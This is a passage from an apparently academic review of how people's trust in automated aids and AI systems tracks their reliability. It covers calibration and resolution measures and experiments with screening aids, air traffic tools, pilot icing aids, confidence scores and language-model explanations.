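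In the reverse case, the user of the worst aid trusts it at 100% on clear bags and 80% on cluttered ones, the user of the middle aid trusts hers at 90% and 70%, and the user of the best aid trusts hers at 80% and 60%. Average trust is now highest for the worst aid and lowest for the best, so the correlation across people is −1. But each person's trust falls by 20 points when her own aid gets 20 points worse, which is a slope of 1. The correlation across people can take any value, regardless of how each person's trust changes with her own aid's capability. To learn whether a person discriminates, an investigator has to measure that person's trust at more than one level of capability.

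### Is resolution only calibration at a finer grain?

Someone might object that resolution doesn't need a separate word. The constant user is well calibrated for bags in general but badly calibrated for both clear bags and cluttered ones. Investigators who measured calibration for each kind of bag would find her errors without another concept.

The algebra supports this up to a point. The average squared gap between trust and capability across the bags splits into parts:

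average of (*p* − *c*)² = (mean bias)² + (1 − slope)² × V + scatter

V is the variance of capability, 0.0225 in the example, and scatter is the variation in trust around the straight line that links it to capability. None of the users has any scatter. The formula gives 0 + (2/3)² × 0.0225 = 0.01 for the compressed user and 0 + 2² × 0.0225 = 0.09 for the inverted user, which match their reliability terms. If the left-hand side is zero, every term on the right must be zero too, so someone whose trust is correct for every kind of case has a slope of 1. The objection is right in the sense that a measure of resolution would reveal no further error in that person's trust.

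It fails when calibration is imperfect, as it usually is. The constant user and the cautious user have the same average squared gap of 0.0225, but the constant user's error comes entirely from her slope and the cautious user's entirely from her bias. A single number for fine-grained calibration would be the same for both, although adding 15 points to every rating would correct only the cautious user. They also make different decisions about the same bags. An investigator could report the errors for clear and cluttered bags separately, but a reader who compares the two errors is then examining resolution.

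"Finer" in this objection could mean narrower ranges of ratings or a more detailed grouping of cases by their features. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe examined the effect of sorting forecasts into wider or narrower ranges of stated probability. They used 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With all the forecasts in one range, the reliability term was zero because the forecasts had no overall bias, and the resolution term was zero because the group's rate of warm outcomes was also the overall rate. Both terms grew as the researchers divided the forecasts into two, five and ten ranges. Narrower ranges can therefore reveal errors and discrimination that wider ones conceal, but they would reveal nothing more about the constant user, who gives the same rating every time. Her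 errors appear only when somebody divides the bags by a feature she has ignored.

That division has no natural stopping point. Suppose that half of the cluttered bags contain dense electronics, on which the aid is right 50% of the time, and half contain tangled clothing, on which it is right 80% of the time. The matched user, who trusts it at 65% on all of them, is a constant user within the cluttered bags. If the investigator keeps dividing until each group holds a single bag, the aid is either right or wrong about that bag, and perfect resolution would require knowing which in advance. A claim that someone's trust has good resolution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which differences in capability the trust follows.

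Finer divisions also leave fewer cases in each group, and chance differences between small groups look like discrimination. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that a decomposition calculated from a sample overstates how good the forecasts could be after recalibration. The effect can be large in a short experiment. If a user sees 20 bags and assigns five different ratings at random, each to four bags, her true forecast resolution is zero, but the calculated figure will average 4/20 × 0.16 = 0.032, which is more than the matched user's true value of 0.0225. With 200 bags it would average 0.0032.

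## Experiments that change the reliability of the whole aid

To test whether trust follows capability, a researcher can make an aid better or worse and see how people respond. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes this as the typical test of appropriate trust. The researcher usually sets the aid's reliability, which in these experiments means the share of all cases it gets right. Some researchers give different groups aids of different reliability, such as 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, while others give each person one aid and change its reliability between blocks of trials. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 publications on trust calibration in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. Of these, 49 compared groups, 25 put each person through every condition, and 22 did both.

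Suppose a baggage screener uses an aid that is 60% reliable in one block and 80% reliable in the next. She states her trust as the percentage of bags she expects the aid to get right, and answers 75% in the first block and 80% in the second. The difference between each answer and the aid's reliability shows her calibration. She overtrusts the aid by 15 points in the first block and is exactly right in the second. Her resolution is how much her trust changes when reliability changes. Her trust rises by 5 points while reliability rises by 20, which is a trust slope of 0.25. If separate groups had used the aid at each reliability, the researcher could calculate only an average slope.

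Many researchers collect data like these but report less. Wischnewski and colleagues found that the most common analysis tests whether people trust the more reliable aid significantly more than the less reliable one, which they point out is only a relative measure. The screener's answers differ in the right direction, yet she still overtrusts the aid at its least reliable. With enough participants, even a slope of 0.05 would be statistically significant.

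The rating scale can also be a problem. Researchers often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement such as "I can trust the system" from 0 to 100. These ratings can show whose trust changes more, but they are not on the same scale as reliability, so the ideal slope is no longer 1.

### People who expect automation to be trustworthy

Lee and See suggested that more trusting people might be better at adjusting their trust to what automation can currently do. Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2014), in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, tested a version of this idea. Their 225 participants searched for weapons in 200 X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid. For one group the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80%, for another it rose from 60% to 80%, and for a third it stayed at 80%. The researchers measured how trustworthy each participant expected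 automation to be, how much they trusted the aid, and how reliable they thought it was.

The group with the unchanging aid is useful because trust may drift as people get used to a task or tire of it. If trust rose by three points in that group and by eight in the group whose aid improved, the improvement would account for only five of the eight points.

Participants who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in the aid, whether it got better or worse. Their high initial trust could explain the stronger response to a decline, since they had further to fall. But they also responded more to an improvement, which makes it more likely that they followed the aid more closely. Greater sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because a change in slope from 0.3 to 0.6 is an improvement, but a change from 1 to 1.5 is an overreaction.

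The difference between more and less trusting people seems to come from how they explain the aid's errors. It disappeared when the researchers manipulated what participants saw as the cause of those errors. In a thesis of the same title, Pop (2013) had reported on 176 participants in the same task and attributed the difference to trusting people's tendency to blame the situation rather than the aid. The two reports may share participants, so they may not be independent evidence.

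This explanation is surprising because a screener who blames a mistake on a cluttered bag has a reason to forgive the aid, so one might expect her trust to change less than that of a screener who blames the software. Perhaps the screener who blames the software gives up on the aid after a few mistakes and stops noticing how often it is right, while the one who blames the bag keeps watching. Pop and colleagues suggest that blaming outside factors helps people understand the situations in which an aid's reliability differs, but they changed the reliability of the whole aid. A direct test would need an aid that does worse in some identifiable situations than in others.

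### Sensitivity to reliability and performance

In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) examined whether people with well-calibrated trust also perform better. The aid's reliability either rose from 80% to 95% or fell from 95% to 80%, in steps of 5 percentage points. One measure, trust sensitivity, is how much a person's trust changes when the aid's actual reliability changes. It is closely related to the trust slope.

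They warned that very sensitive people may overreact. If a person's trust rises from 50% to 95% while reliability rises from 80% to 95%, their slope is 3, and they undertrust the aid by 30 points at the lowest reliability level. Wischnewski and colleagues group trust sensitivity with measures based on correlation, which can be misleading in a different way. Trust ratings of 70%, 71%, 72% and 73% at the four reliability levels would correlate perfectly with reliability, although the slope would be only 0.2.

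Calibration had little association with task performance or with detecting the aid's failures. This seems to be evidence against the practical value of calibration, but the narrow range of reliability may partly explain the result.

As with the X-ray aid, noticing differences in reliability helps only people whose own accuracy lies between the aid's lowest and highest levels, here 80% and 95%. It helps most at 87.5%, the aid's average reliability. A person with that accuracy would be right on 87.5% of cases by always following or always ignoring the aid, and on 90% by following it only in the two best blocks, so the largest possible benefit is 2.5 percentage points. Over 200 cases, chance alone typically moves a person's score by about two points, which would make any relationship between sensitivity and performance harder to detect.

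Changes of five percentage points are also hard to notice. A person who learns after every case whether the aid was right would need about 460 cases at each level of reliability before the expected difference between 80% and 85% was twice its standard error. By the same standard, about 30 cases at each level would distinguish 70% from 90%, and about 4 would distinguish 50% from 100%. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* likewise concludes that people are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones.

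### Aids that improve and aids that get worse

In 2024, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues reported trust separately for aids that improved and aids that got worse, which Merritt and colleagues had not done. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* also covered a much wider range of reliability. Participants briefly saw an image of blue and orange squares in a 51 to 49 ratio and had to say which colour was more common. An aid gave its recommendation before the image appeared.

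In the first experiment, 53 people used an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials, while 45 people used one whose reliability fell from 100% to 50%. Every ten trials they rated how strongly they agreed that they could trust the aid. Nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right.

Trust fell in both groups. In the group whose aid got worse, trust started high and fell after a delay. In the other group, trust declined steadily even though the aid improved from chance accuracy to being right every time.

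Testing both an aid that gets worse and one that improves helps researchers separate the effect of reliability on trust from the effect of time. Anything that lowers trust over time, such as boredom, will look like good resolution if the aid is getting worse and like inverted trust if it is getting better. Suppose trust drops by 25 points when the aid gets worse and by 15 points when it improves. Over a 50-point change in reliability, the slopes are 0.5 and −0.3. If time has the same effect on both groups, averaging the slopes removes that effect and leaves a response to reliability of only 0.1. A researcher who tested only the deteriorating aid would have overestimated this response by a factor of five.

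Boredom alone can't explain the results of the second experiment, in which 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable. The aid's reliability reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust has difficulty recovering once people have used a very unreliable aid. But they recruited the second experiment's participants separately, so people were not randomly assigned to the two starting levels. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than people in the earlier experiment had trusted the 50% aid.

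In both experiments, reliability had a larger effect on trust when people were more confident in their own ability. Lee and See had treated self-confidence mainly as a reason to work without an aid. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that it may also make people feel more able to judge how well the aid performs.

### Judging an aid without knowing the right answers

Someone who never learns the right answers can still notice how often the aid agrees with her. If there are two possible answers, and she and the aid make mistakes independently, the share of cases on which they agree is:

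agreement = *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

Here *a* is her accuracy without the aid and *c* is the aid's reliability. A one-point rise in *c* increases agreement by 2*a* − 1 points. If she is right 70% of the time, improving the aid's reliability from 50% to 100% raises its agreement with her from 50% to 70%. If she is right only 55% of the time, the same improvement raises agreement to 55%.

The trust of people who judge an aid by how often it agrees with them will therefore tend to vary less than the aid's reliability does, especially when they find the task hard. They may respond weakly to a large improvement because they have seen little sign of it. This could also help explain why the more confident participants responded more, if their confidence reflected real skill.

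Agreement also creates a problem for researchers, because people who seem to respond to an assistant's accuracy may be responding to whether it agrees with them. An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) controlled for this. An assistant based on a large language model argued for the correct answer on either all four introductory questions or none of them. In both conditions, it agreed with the participant's initial answer on two questions and disagreed on two.

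Giving people the right answers should solve the problem more directly. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the colour task with 80 people and told them the true answer after every trial. Reliability again rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, but trust did not follow it in either group. People who had started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout the experiment. (The statistical test of that difference has 452 degrees of freedom although it compares only 80 people. The analysis may have counted repeated ratings as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the result.)

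A lack of information therefore can't be the only reason for poor resolution. The participants saw 50 outcomes in each block, far more than anyone would need to tell a perfect aid from one that guesses. Some people may start to repeat their earlier answers when they rate their trust 30 times, or first impressions may be that persistent. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

### When trust and reliance respond differently

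People may also use an aid differently without reporting a change in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked participants in the colour task to answer before seeing the aid's recommendation, then let them change their answer. The researchers analysed 80 of their 139 recruits, excluding those whose initial accuracy was below 56.7%. They measured dependence as the share of disagreements with the aid in which the participant switched to its answer.

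Trust did not change with reliability in either group. Dependence rose by about 2 percentage points per block when the aid improved and fell by about 3 when it got worse. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, though neither trend was. Over the full 50-point range of reliability, the trends amount to a change of 10 to 15 points in dependence.

Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. But people's dependence could change in this way even if they had noticed nothing about the aid. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time. She is wrong every time a perfect aid disagrees with her, but only 30% of the time when an aid that guesses does. Because she feels less sure when she is wrong, she switches on 60% of the disagreements where she is wrong and 40% of those where she is right. Her dependence will then be 46% with the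 guessing aid and 60% with the perfect one, a 14-point difference, although she treats both aids the same way.

This explanation requires people to have some awareness of their own errors, but Holland and colleagues suspect that their participants could not assess their own performance. If so, the participants must have picked up something about the aid that their trust ratings didn't capture.

In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants watched videos of a self-driving car that might need a person to take over. The car's accuracy was 70%, 85% or 95%. Self-reported trust adjusted quickly to each level, by about the second video for participants whom the researchers had first led to overtrust the car. But accuracy had no significant effect on a behavioural measure of trust, based on how often participants agreed with the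 car or switched to its judgement.

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens (2024) in which higher reliability increased trust about twice as much as it increased dependence. So the colour task, where trust did not change, is not typical, and researchers need to measure both trust and dependence.

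### Alarms that people always answer

*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) shows that behaviour can easily give a false impression of trust. In the experiment, 60 students operated a simulated drill by keeping a mouse pointer inside a moving box, which earned them three minerals per second. They could earn another 100 by responding when a cart in a hidden window was ready. An aid sounded an alarm when it classified the cart as ready.

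Four groups of students used aids that were equally good at distinguishing ready carts from unready ones but differed in how readily they sounded the alarm. The aids ranged from one that sounded the alarm for 91% of ready carts and 15% of unready ones to one that did so for 67% of ready carts and 3% of unready ones. Students whose aids sounded the alarm more often also checked the cart after an alarm more often. The researchers concluded that people pay no attention to how the aid behaves and "merely focus on alarm rate".

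But the students answered about 97% of alarms on average, with no difference between groups. People who answer nearly every alarm will make more checks when there are more alarms, so the number of checks is a better measure of the aid's settings than of the students' trust. The groups also didn't differ significantly in the number of unprompted checks or in response speed.

Answering every alarm was also a sensible policy. Suppose a student takes three seconds to check the cart and so loses nine minerals of drilling. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the cart is ready exceeds 9%, and the alarms in every group were correct more often than not. A student who knew exactly how often her alarms were false would therefore have behaved the same as one who had no idea. Zuniga and colleagues attribute the result largely to how little the students lost by checking. The students may well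 have noticed the false alarms, but the study collected no trust ratings that could have shown this. Behaviour can reveal resolution only if researchers choose levels of reliability that call for different decisions.

### Is there a level below which trust collapses?

Lee and See's review contained three estimates of the reliability below which trust falls sharply: 60%, 70% and 90%. Later researchers often cite a threshold of about 70% from Wickens and Dixon (2007), but that is the reliability an aid needs to be useful. Trust could fall at a different point.

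The reliability at which an aid becomes useful also depends on how accurate the user is without it. If trust falls when an aid stops being useful, differences between tasks and users could produce all three estimates in Lee and See's review.

The colour experiments offer some support for 70% as a threshold for an aid's starting reliability, but not for the idea that trust recovers whenever an aid reaches 70%. Trust in the aid that began at 50% continued to fall even though its reliability passed 70% on its way to 100%. Because the experiments tested only two starting levels, the boundary could be anywhere between 50% and 70%, or the effect of the starting level could be gradual. Yu and colleagues (2017) gave people a perfect aid and then blocks at 90%, 80% and 70% in random order. Trust declined steadily at 70% but not at 80% or 90%. This is consistent with a threshold between 70% and 80%,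 but the decline could also reflect the size of the drop from 100% to 70%, which was the largest in the experiment.

To establish a threshold, researchers would need to test several levels of reliability on each side of it, in different orders and with users of different ability. Experiments commonly use only two levels, which can't distinguish a sudden collapse in trust from a gentle decline. Short describes four experiments that compared a lower level of 65% to 70% with an upper level of 90% to 100%. Trust was higher with the more reliable aid in three of them.

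### Recent experiments with forecasts and AI

Short's own experiments also used two levels of reliability, 70% and 90%. Participants, 208 in the first experiment and 163 in the second, decided whether to close a school after seeing an automated snowfall forecast. Higher reliability increased trust, dependence and the accuracy of people's decisions. But trust was high at both levels, and people tended to depend on the more reliable forecasts less than they should have. Average trust can therefore rise with reliability even when people use the better aid too little.

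The snowfall task also shows that an aid's reliability depends on what counts as an error. The school should close if at least six inches of snow fall. A forecast of three inches when five fall and a forecast of four when six fall are both wrong by two inches, but only the second leads to the wrong decision. Short counts a forecast as an error only if it leads to the wrong decision. Someone who judges forecasts by inches would think the same system less reliable, and her lower trust would not necessarily be a mistake.

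Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied an AI system that assesses images of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. They assigned each of 418 people in the UK to one of five sets of 15 cases, and the system's accuracy differed between sets. They also varied how much participants learned about the system beforehand. The set of cases explained substantially more of the variation in people's judgements than the introductory information did. Information about the system's limitations was the only kind that reliably affected calibration, and only in judgements of individual cases. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

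The effect of the set of cases may not be a response to accuracy, because participants did not see the true diagnoses and the sets also differed in their images and in the scores that the system displayed. One additional mistake in a set of 15 changes accuracy by almost seven percentage points, so a set's accuracy is only a rough guide to how good the system is in general. Participants had difficulty distinguishing their trust in the system from their estimates of its accuracy, which gives some support to comparing trust with a success rate, at least for people new to a system.

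### What one level of reliability leaves out

Researchers who set one level of reliability for a whole block can learn whether people notice that an aid has become better or worse overall, but not whether people know which cases are difficult for it. In the colour task, every image had the same ratio of blue to orange, so people had little basis for predicting where the aid would fail. The aids in these experiments also mostly did one job, so people couldn't trust one function more than another.

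Suppose the X-ray aid from the earlier example deteriorates from 95% to 85% on clear bags and from 65% to 55% on cluttered ones, so its overall reliability falls from 80% to 70%. The first screener trusts it at 80% on every bag before the change and 70% on every bag afterwards. Her trust slope between blocks is 1 and her mean bias is zero in both, but her trust is wrong by 15 points on every bag. The second screener doesn't notice the deterioration and trusts the aid at 95% on clear bags and 65% on cluttered ones throughout. Her slope between blocks is 0, but her trust is right before the change and 10 points too high after it. A researcher who recorded one average rating per block would conclude that the second screener, not the first, had poor resolution.

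## Experiments in which the aid does better on some cases than others

To find out whether people know which cases are difficult for an aid, a researcher can keep the aid's overall accuracy constant and mix easy cases with hard ones. In the X-ray example, the constant user's trust is exactly right on average, so the researcher needs separate ratings for clear and cluttered bags to see that she trusts the aid equally on both.

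Some researchers vary a feature of the situation, such as how cluttered a bag is, and see whether people know that it affects the aid. Others display the aid's confidence in each answer and see whether people trust the aid more when its confidence is higher. People need less knowledge to succeed with a display. A baggage screener who follows the display perfectly may never notice that confidence is lower for cluttered bags, and if the display broke, she might go back to trusting the aid equally on every bag.

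### Telling controllers where an aid is weak

Air traffic controllers can use a conflict probe, software that detects aircraft likely to come too close to each other. *Air Traffic Controller Trust in a Conflict Probe during Free Flight* (Metzger, Parasuraman and colleagues, 1998) explained why a probe might be less useful under free flight, a concept that would give pilots more freedom to choose their own routes in real time. A pilot might resolve a conflict before the controller did, or create a new one.

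Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, examined whether controllers would allow for a tool being less reliable in some situations. In a simulation, the controllers looked for conflicts using a tool that was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in free-flight scenarios, where some aircraft deviated from their flight plans. One group was given a little training beforehand, which taught them that the tool would do worse in those scenarios.

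The trained controllers trusted the tool less in free flight, as Masalonis had predicted. Yet they were also more likely in general to accept its judgements without question, which was usually the right thing to do. Masalonis measured acceptance with a new questionnaire, so this result is self-reported. The two findings are compatible if a controller who knows where a tool is weak also knows where she can rely on it. Lee and See cite similar results. In Riley (1994), people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. In two other studies, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one.

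The trust ratings are weak evidence that trust followed the tool's performance, because the trained controllers may have just repeated what they learned in training. The training also did not improve overall performance. Trained controllers reported more of the real conflicts but also more false ones, so they had become more willing to report conflicts but no better at recognising them.

Trust was related to unquestioning acceptance only in the untrained group. Perhaps the trained controllers based their decisions on the type of scenario, while the untrained ones relied on their general feeling about the tool. If so, training can change how people use an aid by some means other than changing their trust in it.

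In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) tested a similar kind of training with a useful control. Sixteen volunteers with no experience of the work rerouted aircraft around severe weather, weighing the weather against congestion and delay. In most scenarios, an aid recommended one or more routes. Half of the volunteers received extra training on how the aid produced its recommendations and when to trust them.

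The trained group did better with the aid, but only when the workload was high. Woroch and colleagues think people with a low workload had time to compare the routes themselves. In scenarios without the aid, the extra training made no difference, which suggests that it taught people about the aid and not about rerouting in general. But with only eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in rerouting skill.

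### Showing pilots an aid's changing confidence

This kind of training requires someone to know in advance which situations are hard for the aid. If the aid can estimate its own chance of being right, designers can display that estimate instead. McGuirl and Sarter tried this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), with an aid that helped pilots deal with icing. They argued that people who know only an aid's overall reliability struggle to decide whether to follow it in a particular case.

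Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to an icing condition when that response wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

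The more precise estimates are evidence of better calibration, since they concern the aid's overall accuracy. The stalls and reversals are better evidence about resolution and temporal specificity, because a pilot who knows only the aid's overall accuracy has no reason to trust it more on one approach than on another. But this evidence is indirect, since a display that keeps changing may also keep pilots alert, and alert pilots might stall less often whatever they think of the aid.

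### Confidence scores for an AI's predictions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of confidence displays for AI advice in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, eight at each of five levels of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. Participants made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the AI's.

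Half of the participants saw a confidence score, which was the number of times out of 10 that the AI was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues had checked that the AI's stated probabilities matched its actual success rates. They measured trust by how often participants chose the AI's prediction when it differed from their own.

Participants who did not see the AI's confidence score switched to the AI about equally often at every level of its confidence. They learned after each case whether the AI had been right, but even from 60 outcomes they had not learned which cases were difficult for it. Participants who saw the score switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and about as often as the others when it was lower. The score therefore increased average reliance and made it more selective.

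In half of the conditions, participants had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it. The score had the same effect in these conditions, which were a stricter test because participants couldn't accept a prediction just for looking plausible.

Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations by showing nine new participants a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. The researchers expected an uncertain prediction to produce an ambivalent-looking chart, which would warn people not to trust the prediction. But these participants switched about equally often at all levels of the AI's confidence, like those who had seen neither a chart nor a score. Nine people are too few to rule out a small effect, but the confidence score had a clear effect in a group of the same size.

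### Calibration and discrimination gaps

Language models often give an answer and an explanation without a confidence score, so people have to judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. The calibration gap is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's confidence match the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

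The two main experiments had 301 participants, who judged 40 answers each. Two hundred saw answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and 101 saw GPT-4o's short answers to trivia questions. (All three models are now several generations old.) For each answer, participants read the model's explanation and stated the probability that the answer was correct.

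Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted the probabilities into ranges of equal width and found the difference between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each range. They then averaged the sizes of these differences, giving more weight to ranges that contained more answers. Like the reliability term of the Brier score, this measure is zero for someone who always states the model's overall accuracy. They measured discrimination by the AUC, the chance that a person gives a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. (Their printed formula gives no credit for ties, which would penalise people who favour round numbers, but they name a statistic that normally counts ties as half.)

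| Measure | Source of the confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | The model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error | People reading default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error | People reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC | The model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC | People reading default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
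| AUC | People reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people judged the models' answers worse than the models' own confidence did, on both calibration and discrimination. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, people were poorly calibrated mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-4o, the discrimination gap was 0.188, the largest of the three. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people trusted the right one more only about 59% of the time. The calibration gap for GPT-4o was only 0.024, so measuring calibration alone would have made people's judgments look almost as good as the model's own confidence.

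The choice of questions probably made people look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, which meant including unusually many hard ones. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have overtrusted it by 22 percentage points. Raising trust by the same amount on every question doesn't affect the AUC.

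### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models produce explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". Each participant saw one version of the explanation per question, and the version varied between participants. People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident.

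The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of low-confidence explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or less, and of high-confidence ones when it was above 75%. The results are in the bottom row for each measure in the table. Discrimination improved for all three models, and this closed about 65% of the gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM2 and 51% for GPT-4o. Calibration also improved, and for GPT-4o people's error was smaller than the model's.

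The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which inflates those results. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was still 0.649, compared with 0.589 for default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less sure, produced similar improvements.

No participant in these experiments used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. The phrase "I am sure" accompanied answers in which the model had low confidence, so it was a poor guide to accuracy. If the wording matched consistently, people might learn to take more notice of it, and their discrimination could then improve further.

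### More trust without better discrimination

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase about confidence in about nine words. Longer explanations made people trust the answers more but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference. On Lee and See's diagram, a longer explanation moves every point upwards without making the line steeper.

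Zhang and colleagues noticed the same pattern in an earlier study of deception detection by Lai and Tan. Participants were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI 87% of the time. Various displays, including the AI's overall accuracy and several types of explanation, made people more willing to accept its predictions, whether right or wrong. Their decisions still improved, because the AI was much more accurate than they were. If someone follows such an AI on an extra 10% of cases, chosen at random, her accuracy will rise by 3.6 percentage points. Better decisions are therefore not enough to show that a display has improved discrimination.

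Explanations can also make people more confident in their own answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants recorded an answer and their confidence in it before seeing an AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing the AI's explanation. Confidence increased, but accuracy was 49.8% with the AI's answer alone and 48.8% with the explanation added. The researchers had told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most participants would probably have done better by always accepting its answer.

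### When better discrimination doesn't improve decisions

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, showing participants the AI's confidence score made their reliance on the AI more selective but did not make their final predictions more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was also more accurate than participants at every level of its confidence, so someone with only the score to go on could do no better than to follow the AI every time.

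People had even less to contribute on the multiple-choice questions in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers, but their own answers were no better.

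Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores may improve decisions when people have information that the AI lacks. They tried to create this situation by withholding marital status, the most important of the eight facts, from one version of the AI and telling participants so. The change made no significant difference to how often participants relied on the AI. Their continued reliance was reasonable, because withholding marital status lowered the AI's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%.

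### Reliance that reflects the user's own ability

People may rely on an aid selectively because their own ability varies from case to case, not because their trust in the aid does. Suppose two screeners who work alone are both right on 97% of clear bags and 60% of cluttered ones. One trusts the X-ray aid at 80% on every bag. The other trusts it at 95% on clear bags and 65% on cluttered ones, which matches its accuracy. If each follows the aid whenever she trusts it more than herself, both will ignore it on clear bags and follow it on cluttered ones. They behave identically, although the first has a trust slope of 0 and the second a slope of 1. An investigator who inferred trust from reliance would wrongly conclude that both trusted the aid more on cluttered bags, where it is less accurate.

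In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of self-confidence before seeing the AI's answer reduced people's odds of switching to that answer by about 42% when it conflicted with their own. Someone who would have switched half the time would switch about 37% of the time with one more point of confidence.

Measures of agreement can mislead because people may agree with an aid more often when it is more accurate, even if they ignore its advice. Suppose a person and an AI answer yes-or-no questions independently. The person is right on 85% of easy questions and the AI on 95%, while both are right on 55% of hard ones. They will agree on about 82% of the easy questions and half of the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues used agreement as a second measure, but they regarded switching as the stricter measure because it counts only deliberate choices between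 conflicting predictions.

Asking people how much they trust each answer avoids some of these problems, but their own knowledge still affects their ratings. A historian who knows that a model has given the wrong date will rate its answer as unlikely, even if she doesn't know what kinds of questions the model usually gets wrong. The shortest explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment show how this could happen. They contained an answer and a phrase about confidence, and the researchers had assigned the phrase without regard to whether the answer was right. Since the phrase was uninformative, the average AUC of 0.57 must have come from the questions and answers themselves, and perhaps partly from chance. Much of the AUC of about 0.59 with default explanations may have come from the same source. To measure trust in the aid alone, researchers can ask people for a rating after showing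 them the case but before showing them the aid's answer.

Researchers can also separate trust from ability by first measuring how accurate people are without the aid, then choosing cases on which the aid's accuracy varies but people's own accuracy stays the same. If people still rely on the aid more where it is more accurate, differences in their own ability can't be the reason. Researchers can make a similar comparison among cases on which people felt equally sure by recording their confidence before they see the advice, but this depends on people reporting their confidence accurately.

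Another solution is to give similar cases to people with and without a confidence display, as Zhang and colleagues did. The cases are equally hard for both groups, so any difference in how selectively they rely on the AI must come from the display. Self-doubt can't explain the result. A low confidence score might make people doubt themselves by suggesting that the case is hard for everyone, but that would make them switch to the AI more often when its confidence was low, and the display produced the opposite pattern. Self-doubt may therefore have made the display's effect on trust look smaller than it was.

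## Experiments with several functions or several aids

To measure functional specificity, researchers give people several functions or several separate aids, make only one faulty, and see whether trust in the others falls. If it does, trust is system-wide, and if trust falls only in the faulty one, it is component-specific. Keller and Rice contrasted these two patterns in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), and later researchers have kept the terms.

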